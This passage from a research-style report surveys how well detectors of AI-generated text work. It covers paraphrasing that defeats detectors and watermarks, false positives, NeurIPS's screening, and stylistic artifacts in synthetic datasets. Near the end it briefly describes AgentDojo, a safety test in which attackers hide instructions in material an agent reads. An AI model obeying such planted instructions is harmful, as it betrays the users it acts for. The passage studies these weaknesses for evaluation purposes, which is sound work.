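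These were the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their nearest predecessor's. Across all pairs of versions, the more the vocabularies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one version detected the other. Detection also failed in the other direction: classifiers trained on versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A simpler detector based on word frequencies failed at the same points, so feature-based methods have this weakness too.

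Retraining on every version helps, but it can also increase the number of human texts flagged. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 classifiers, one per version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The figure would have been 21% (1 − 0.99²³) if the classifiers' mistakes had been independent, but they overlapped. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram also missed most of them.

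Editing gradually removes the signs that detectors rely on. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced nearly a quarter of a model's text with another model's words, DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8. Paraphrasing the whole text reduces detection more. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues ran passages of about 300 tokens through a paraphrasing model several times. The AUROC of probability-based detectors fell from 0.965 to 0.252. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a trained RoBERTa detector caught every original but only 60% of the paraphrases.

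Those detectors were not trained on paraphrases. A paraphrasing model leaves patterns of its own, so a classifier trained on its output can still do well, as the one by Sun and colleagues did.

### A theoretical limit

Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how well any detector could do, and their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text. If all possible texts were sorted into a model pile and a human pile in the way that best separates the two sources, TV would be the share of model texts that land in the model pile minus the share of human texts that land there. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

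A detector also sorts texts into two piles, flagged and not flagged, so it can't do better than the best possible sorting. The share of model texts it catches is therefore at most its false-positive rate plus TV. Adding up this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At a false-positive rate of 1%, such a detector could catch at most 51% of model texts. To catch 90% at that rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

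The formula is a mathematical fact, but the conclusion that detection will get harder as models improve also assumes that better models have a smaller TV. Sadasivan and colleagues found this pattern in small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, and in four sizes of GPT-2, an old base model. For GPT-2, they merged all tokens into five groups to make the calculation manageable, which can only hide differences.

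Chatbots may not follow the same pattern, because their developers don't train them only to imitate human text. Mitchell and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on human feedback could weaken the link between a model's ability and TV. Later evidence fits this. As described earlier, Pangram flagged far more text by instruction-tuned models than by base models, and GPT-6 Astra's word choice is further from human writing than the older GPT-4.1's.

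### Longer texts and more samples

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the formula but argue that TV grows with the amount of text from the same writer. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of a person's, and nothing else distinguishes them. For one post, TV is 0.1 and the best possible AUROC is about 0.6. For 100 independent posts from one account, TV rises to about 0.68 and the best possible AUROC to about 0.95.

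If the distributions of human and model text differ at all, enough samples will separate them. The number needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions for a single text, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples. Sentences from one essay help less than separate posts because the sentences share a topic and depend on one another.

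In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. They also report that the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.97 when they compared sequences of six words instead of single words. The second result is less convincing because few six-word sequences occur twice in a small collection, so even two sets of texts by the same writer might look very different.

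This reply is useful to a social network that suspects an account of being a bot, because the network can collect hundreds of posts, but not to a teacher with one short essay. It also assumes that all the text comes from the same kind of writer, which is false if a student writes half the essays and generates the rest.

Present detectors often fall far short of the limit. The share of model texts a detector catches, minus its false-positive rate, can't exceed TV, so a good result shows that TV is large. The classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, so TV was at least about 0.96 for those abstracts. The human and machine versions hardly overlapped, yet the classifier trained on Meta's older models caught only 3.8% of the rewrites because it had learned other models' tells. TV could be much smaller for other prompts, or for a model trained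 to imitate one particular writer.

Developers can also make a model's text differ more from human text by adding a watermark, a deliberate signal, unlike tells, which are side effects of training. For example, the model can be made to choose slightly more often from a secret list of tokens that changes with the preceding token. Anyone with the key can then count those tokens. Watermarks are easier to detect than tells but can be just as fragile. Repeated paraphrasing by Sadasivan and colleagues cut the detection rate for one such scheme from 99.3% to 9.7%.

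## How often detectors and readers are right

To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need texts of known origin. They usually take human texts from before ChatGPT and have models write the rest. These tests work well for purely human or purely machine text, but teachers and editors often have to judge text that mixes the two.

### Jabarian and Imas's comparison

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, taken from novels, résumés, news articles, blogs, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length.

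With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's own scale, the error rates were:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Model texts missed (range across the four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few model-written texts, but only because it flagged nearly everything. When Jabarian and Imas raised its threshold until it flagged 1% of the human passages, it missed over 99% of the model-written ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the genre and the model. A teacher who tries a free detector of this age and rightly finds it useless would be wrong to assume the same of the commercial ones.

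Short texts caused more errors. To compare lengths, Jabarian and Imas gave each detector a separate threshold for each genre, chosen to maximise the share of model texts it caught minus the share of human texts it flagged. They chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors, so the results for ordinary passages are a best case. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a user with one fixed threshold couldn't match both. The ranges below cover the different genres and, for missed texts, the four models:

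| Passages | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés, about 800–1,000 words | Human flagged | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
| | Model missed | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| News and blogs, about 200–460 words | Human flagged | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% |
| | Model missed | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Reviews, about 80–130 words | Human flagged | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% |
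| | Model missed | 0–2.0% | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Under 50 words, without news | Human flagged | 0–2.5% | 1.7–3.3% | – |
| | Model missed | 0–6.7% | 0–20.0% | – |

Originality.ai gave no score for some of the shortest passages. The last two rows leave out news because only about nine news passages were that short, too few for a useful rate.

An institution can also start by setting a maximum false-positive rate, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's texts, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them, because it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Its false-positive rate stayed at 0.7% whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, probably because it gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1.

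### Newer models and imitated styles

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before ChatGPT was released. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from simple prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and another 297 imitating the human authors.

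| Texts | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Model, simple prompt | Missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Model, imitating an author | Missed | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Model, imitating a scientist | Missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. All three detectors were worst at identifying model text in scientific writing, possibly because scientific prose is already dense and impersonal, like a chatbot's usual style. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 passages in which Gemini imitated a scientist.

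The miss rates also depend on how researchers treat the label "mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero give to texts they classify as partly human. Epoch AI counted it as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but their true false-positive rates could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives is

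(1 − *p*)^495

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.6%, so the test makes rates above 0.6% unlikely. Dividing 3 by the number of texts gives nearly the same limit. At a rate of 0.6%, a university that checked 10,000 human essays would flag about 60 of them. But the passages weren't fully independent, because each author supplied five. If a detector always flagged either all of an author's passages or none, there would be only 99 independent tests, and the limit would be about 3%.

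Larger tests estimate error rates more precisely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when almost no text should have been machine-written. With so few errors, that rate of 0.01% is consistent with the company's own figure of 0.0041%, reported by The Decoder. Pangram 4 did less well in other languages, catching only 71% of the model texts in a non-English benchmark. In Desai and colleagues' study of texts by 34 models, version 4.1 flagged none of the fully human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully machine-written ones.

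Results for rewritten text are much less consistent. When Jabarian and Imas put their model passages through a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram missed 0–5% of them, Originality.ai 2–21% and GPTZero 26–77%, depending on the genre and model. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram gave a score of zero to all 306 rewritten abstracts that a model had produced from 2013–2015 papers. In Pangram's own tests, version 4 had a detection rate of 98.83% across 13 such tools. The studies used different tools, texts and versions of Pangram, so none of these rates reliably predicts how a detector will perform on other rewritten text.

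### Edited and mixed text

Detectors disagree more about published articles than their results on test passages suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the "AI-generated" articles human and 10 of the "human" articles AI or mixed. Nobody knows how the articles were written, so this can't show which detector was wrong. Some may have been written partly by people, in which case neither "AI-generated" nor "human" would be quite right.

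Much student and professional writing falls in between. Saha and Feizi, in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, asked whether a human text that a model has lightly polished should count as AI-generated. They built a collection of about 15,000 texts polished to different degrees and tested twelve detectors on it. *SnapJudge* (2026) used the same collection to test other detectors, including EditLens, the method Pangram uses to score AI assistance. These are the shares flagged by Binoculars and by a version of EditLens built on Llama:

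| Amount of polishing | EditLens | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Minor | 12.9% | 6.4% |
| Major | 65.1% | 18.2% |

How to judge EditLens's 12.9% flag rate depends on the answer to Saha and Feizi's question. Each flag could lead to a false accusation if minor polishing is allowed, but EditLens missed 87% of the violations if it is forbidden.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds that models leave a recognisable overall style when they write a text but not when they edit one. Some linking words are still signs of editing. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human writing, and "consequently" 21 times.

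Some detectors now try to report how much a model changed a text. Pangram illustrates its version 3.0 with a human-written paragraph of literary criticism that ChatGPT edited in three ways. The detector labeled the paragraph "lightly edited" when ChatGPT cleaned it up for a journal, "moderately edited" when ChatGPT made the language more vibrant, and "fully AI" when ChatGPT rewrote it in the style of the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. The last label is reasonable as a description of the wording, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that ChatGPT came up with the ideas.

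Detectors can also misjudge how much of a text a chatbot wrote. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with different amounts of chatbot text through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use. The results suggest that Turnitin may overestimate light use and underestimate heavy use. This would make a student who asked for help with two sentences look more like one who asked for half an essay.

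A detector's percentage score can also be hard to interpret. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that a model wrote the essay, the probability that the student used one at some stage, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. The paper also distinguishes judging whether a text resembles machine writing from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A detector analyzes only the finished text, so it can help with the first but can't do the second.

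The right label for a mixed text depends on the rule someone wants to enforce. Suppose one student writes an essay in Korean and has a chatbot translate it, while another has a chatbot write an essay from the title and corrects a few words. A model chose most of the English words in both essays, so "mostly model-worded" would be an accurate label for either. A language teacher might object equally to both, but a history teacher who wants to assess the argument would care mainly about the second. To find out whose argument it is, the teacher would have to look at drafts and notes or talk to the student.

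### Non-native English writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which *Who Wrote This?* recounts. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

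People writing in a second language tend to use more common words, which lowers the perplexity of their text and probably explains the false positives on their writing. Hard-negative mining can reduce these errors if the human texts include enough by second-language writers.

Recent evidence from real applications is more reassuring. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect and three after. In the earlier cycles, GPTZero labelled 0.1–0.3% of the essays AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1% AI-written. The study found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests.

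This makes a bias as large as the one in 2023 very unlikely for these detectors and applicants. A small bias could remain, because there were few false positives to compare. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also write better English than many language learners. Pangram reports in its documentation that version 3.3 has a lower false-positive rate on non-native English than the previous version. It also lists kinds of text that the detector handles less well, including bullet-point lists, technical manuals, templated writing and dense equations.

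In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Its false-positive rate was similar for both groups before ChatGPT, so most of the gap probably reflects heavier chatbot use by international applicants rather than detector error. A ban on AI writing would therefore affect them more even if the detector were perfectly accurate.

### Human readers

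People who use chatbots a lot can become very good at recognising their writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked readers to judge whether articles were AI-generated and explain their answers. Readers who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. The researchers then gave 300 articles to five experts. eSchool News (2025) describes them as people experienced in both using generative AI and analysing language, such as teachers, writers and editors. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. The experts did better than most of the detectors tested, even though some of the articles came from a newer model or had been paraphrased.

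Besides the sentence patterns described earlier, the experts relied heavily on vocabulary and considered how formal, original and clear the writing was. Their success shows how well a panel of skilled readers can judge articles, but it is a poor guide to how well a single teacher would do, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes.

University admissions staff did much worse. Isley and colleagues asked five of them to rate up to 100 application essays on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero had labelled half the essays AI-written, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. The staff's AUROC was 0.70. Their ratings matched GPTZero's labels for 68% of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale and 70% of those they placed on the human side. These figures imply that they suspected about 70% of the AI essays and a third of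 the human ones. One of the five gave nearly every essay the same score, which lowered the overall result.

The gap between the two studies probably has several causes. The admissions staff weren't chosen for their experience with chatbots, and their result is based on individual ratings rather than a majority vote. The applicants may also have edited the chatbot's text or supplied personal details, which would make an essay harder to recognise than an article a researcher generated.

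The staff gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the applicant's background and a separate measure of the essay's quality. GPTZero's label made no clear difference to the marks once the researchers accounted for the staff's suspicion. Because that suspicion was unreliable, an applicant who wrote every word but sounded like a chatbot would probably lose marks too.

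### What a flag means

A false-positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of flags are correct. As with a single tell, that also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that models wrote in the first place. If the base rate is *b*, the probability that a flagged text is model-written is

*b*(1 − FN) / [*b*(1 − FN) + (1 − *b*)FP]

where FN is the false-negative rate and FP the false-positive rate. Take a detector that misses 10% of model texts and flags 1% of human ones, and use it on 10,000 texts:

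| Model-written texts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |

In the last row, slightly more than half of the detector's flags are wrong. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 90%, while catching every model text would raise it only to 50%. When model text is rare, reducing false positives therefore matters far more than catching the few model texts the detector misses.

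The same calculation gives a much worse result for the admissions staff. If they suspected 70% of AI essays and a third of human ones, and one essay in ten was AI-written, about one in five of their suspicions would be correct.

Using a detector can also change the base rate. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* describes a lecturer who ran Pangram on students' short responses to course readings. Pangram flagged none of 278 responses from before ChatGPT. In autumn 2025, it labelled 42% of a sample of 50 as AI or mixed. That share fell to 6% the following spring, when the lecturer told students about the checks and gave zeros for AI-written responses. Students may have gone back to writing for themselves, or some may have become better at hiding their use of chatbots.

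If students did stop, each remaining flag became less reliable. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1% of the autumn flags would be false, compared with about 16% of the spring flags. The actual false-positive rate for these responses may well be lower, but if a detector ever flags innocent students, the share of its flags that are false grows as it deters more students.

Checking several texts by the same person also increases the risk of a false accusation. Each applicant in the study by Isley and colleagues submitted at least five essays. In the 2022 cycle, whose deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays AI or mixed, but 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. An admissions office that treated either label as proof of cheating would have wrongly accused those applicants. Counting only the AI label reduces the figures to 0.1% of essays and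 0.5% of applicants.

### Economics papers

Errors matter less for estimates of how common AI writing is, because researchers can correct for them without knowing which texts the detector got wrong. If they know both error rates, they can calculate

true share = (share flagged − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

If a detector with the error rates in the example above flags 25% of texts, the estimated share written by models is (0.25 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 27%. But if it flags only 1%, the estimate is zero, because false positives alone could account for all the flags.

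The 25% is close to what Goldsmith-Pinkham found when he also checked working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Pangram flagged at least one 300-word stretch as AI-written in roughly a quarter of the recent papers. The share of AI writing rose sharply in 2025. Pangram supplied $5,000 worth of free access for the analysis.

A paper is counted if even one stretch is flagged, so the detector has many chances to make a mistake. A paper of 10,000 words has about 33 such stretches. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written stretches, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 28% of entirely human-written papers at least once. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 3%. But Pangram flagged almost nothing in papers from 2022, so false positives can't explain the later increase unless economists' own writing has since changed in a way that causes more of them.

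This is evidence that many economics papers now contain passages that models wrote or heavily edited, but it doesn't mean that models wrote a quarter of the text.

### NeurIPS's screening of position papers

NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, used Pangram to make decisions about individual papers. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram split each paper into windows of 250–350 words, and the paper's score was the share of windows it flagged. Pangram flagged at least half the windows in 70.5% of submissions and every window in 28.2%.

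As a check, the organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None scored 50% or more, so by the method used above for zero errors, the false-positive rate at that cut-off is unlikely to exceed 1.9%. Even if the rate were 1.9% and every author had obeyed the rule, only about 18 of the roughly 970 submissions would have scored 50% or more, but more than 680 did. If human-written submissions resemble FAccT papers, nearly all of these high-scoring submissions must contain text that a model wrote or substantially changed.

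But the rule allowed some use of AI, so the organisers also needed to know whether permitted editing could produce a high score. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten old FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 edit or replace it in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses, but none of the permitted edits and no passage in which the model had written 20% or less. Ten passages is a small sample, though. Even if Pangram flagged a quarter of all passages with a permitted kind of edit, there would be a 6% chance that it flagged none of the ten.

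The organisers then repeated the screening with windows of about 100 words, so that a few model-written sentences would affect less of the score. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of this drop came from missed AI text. All ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT had scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones. At that rate, if every paper that scored at least 90% in the first screening had been entirely machine-written, about 30% of submissions would still have done so in the second. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that many of these papers mixed human and model text, although the 30% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only ten papers.

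NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal. Of these, 77 were rejected because they scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and were suspect for other reasons, such as an author with several solo papers or another rejected submission. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or failed to say whether they had.

Some of the additional grounds are stronger evidence than others. A false statement about AI use would be a breach in itself, but writing several papers alone is weak evidence because people can do that without a chatbot. If Pangram misclassifies one paper because of its author's style, it is likely to misclassify that author's other papers too, so two high scores for the same author are weaker evidence than two independent findings.

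Another 123 papers scored from 80% up to 90%, and their authors could appeal. NeurIPS asked them for an online version history showing the paper before and after the most substantial AI edits, and an analysis showing that those edits had added no new substantive content. An author who had followed the rule but kept no drafts would have found this hard to provide.

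## What tells do to machine-written datasets

Developers often have language models write examples for training or testing other models, because models are cheap, fast and always available. The main weakness of these examples is that they resemble one another, which checking them one at a time can miss. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 continue a very short Kafka story 100 times, from the point where a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's versions resembled that. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

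Each continuation is a plausible ending, and someone who saw only one might find it original. Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why studies disagree about whether models are creative, because people who have read many answers to the same prompt are harder to impress.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five variants of the request "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including these two, "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

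The stories averaged 640 words, so 20 of them make about 12,800 words. "Elias" would occur about 31 times in that much text at the models' rate, but 0.03 times at its rate in 2,700 contemporary novels. A reader who saw only one story would notice just a slightly unusual name.

The bare prompt encourages repetition, although Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. The stories in the models' training data don't explain the repetition well either. Of the 78,958 stories that OLMo 3 saw after pre-training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they haven't tested this. If a few thousand stories can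 have so much influence, a developer can't predict which words a model will overuse just by counting how often they appear in its training data.

### Similarity within and across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were nearly as close, with average similarities between pairs of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82.

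Randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they answer different requests and so share neither topic nor format. Jiang and colleagues describe them only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding comparison, pairing answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

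Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas themselves. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. They also calculated the effective number of comparisons, exp(*H*), where *H* is the Shannon index described earlier. For the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the number was 1.86, which is slightly less varied than an even split between two comparisons.

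Nobody knows how much more varied human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and many human writers might also favour that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

### Repeated phrases and Cosmopedia's instructions

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* compares how often people and models repeat whole phrases. If every four-word sequence in a text occurred only once, the share of distinct sequences would be 100%:

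| Text | Writer | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| *The Education of Henry Adams*, excerpt | Human | 98.9% |
| *The Inner Life of an AI* | ChatGPT | 75.6% |
| Large mixed collection | Human | 88.7% |
| Large mixed collection | Various models | 68.8% |

The two large collections have eight million tokens each, so the counts of "one of the most" given earlier can be compared directly. *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 memoir that a person assembled from ChatGPT's output, contains "as an AI" 110 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. The comparison with Adams involves only an early chatbot and one literary author, so the large collections are better evidence, though some of their repetition could come from models answering the same prompts several times.

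Prompts also affect how often grammatical templates recur. Cosmopedia is a training corpus of textbook passages, blog posts, stories and how-to articles that the model Mixtral wrote from detailed instructions. Shaib and colleagues gave those instructions to OLMo-7B and found a six-tag template in 99.1% of the resulting texts. When they had OLMo continue 100-token excerpts from its pre-training corpus, Dolma, the share was 82.6%.

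Both figures describe OLMo's output, since the researchers didn't score Cosmopedia itself. The same model generated both sets of texts, using the most probable token at every step, so the difference must come from the prompts. But the comparison doesn't control for length. The texts had 14 templates per 1,000 words with Cosmopedia's instructions and 12 with the Dolma openings, a much smaller gap, so the original difference may be mostly due to the instructions producing longer texts.

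### How style gives away the label

Repetition can make a dataset misleading if it differs between the labels. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that flags harmful requests to a chatbot, and has a model write 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples. The prompt for the harmful ones asks for "realistic, detailed requests", and the prompt for the others asks for "everyday questions". Models often copy words from their prompts, so "detailed" ends up in 400 of the harmful examples and 20 of the harmless ones. Real users, in this invented case, use the word equally often for both:

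| Messages | With "detailed" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 500 generated, harmful | 400 | 100 |
| 500 generated, harmless | 20 | 480 |
| 500 real, harmful | 25 | 475 |
| 500 real, harmless | 25 | 475 |

A classifier that flags every message containing "detailed" would correctly label about 880 of the 1,000 generated messages but only about 500 of the 1,000 real ones, which is no better than chance. Testing it on generated messages the developer set aside wouldn't reveal the problem, because the word predicts the label there too.

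Researchers do use separate prompts for separate labels. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) includes a set of emails generated by asking a model to imagine it was planning to send either "an email message" or "a spam email message". Those prompt openings are almost identical, which is better than in the invented case, but a classifier trained on the emails could still learn the model's idea of spam and miss what spammers actually send.

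### Natural-language inference

This problem is older than chatbots. In natural-language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true or must be false. To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The instructions gave this example:

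| Sentence | Text |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Must be true | There are animals outdoors. |
| Might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Must be false | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, although choosing the label should require the premise too. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more genres, it was right 52–54% of the time, compared with 35%.

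The workers had left clues, which researchers call annotation artifacts. To write a false sentence, they often used "nobody" or described someone as asleep, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the premise describes. For true sentences they used general words such as "outdoors", perhaps because the example did. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were the "might be true" kind.

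These clues also inflated the scores of systems that read both sentences. The best of three systems labeled 86.5% of SNLI correctly, but only 72.7% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Those items may also be harder for other reasons, so the clues may not explain the whole drop.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the exercise with almost the same instructions but used GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B instead of crowd workers. A stronger classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 86–96% of the time on the models' versions and 72% of the time on the human version. A simple classifier using just ten words exceeded 60% on each model's version, but ten words barely helped on the human version.

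When GPT-4 contradicted a premise, it most often wrote that people were swimming. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated, which had 133,629 pairs. Yet when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 items by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. The dataset would therefore have passed a quality check of individual items despite the repetition.

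The models' hypotheses shared many of these clues with one another and with human-written hypotheses. The classifier trained on human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on human ones. All three models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, so a careful developer today might produce a dataset with fewer of these clues.

### Safety datasets and agent tests

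Recent audits have found similar clues in tests of truthfulness and safety. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tried to separate right answers from wrong ones using only six surface features of the text. On HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers, this reached an AUROC of 0.973, largely because right and wrong answers differed in word count. The same features worked much less well on SNLI (0.591) and barely at all on some other datasets. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audited tests that pair images with requests and found that the label in one dataset depended entirely on which part of the dataset an item came from.

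Combining datasets can create the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts on a mixture of 18 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the malicious-prompt classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. A held-out dataset can also contain new kinds of attack, which would lower the score even if the classifier had not relied on stylistic clues.

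For AI agents, the clue may be a tool's name or a piece of formatting. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. They built a classifier that used only whether each tool's calls had mostly been unsafe. Its F1 score was 0.901 on a mixture of domains but 0.495 on domains it hadn't seen, where most of the tools were new. In data from a second test, AgentHarm, labelling every step unsafe gave an F1 score of 0.836, because 72% of the steps were unsafe.

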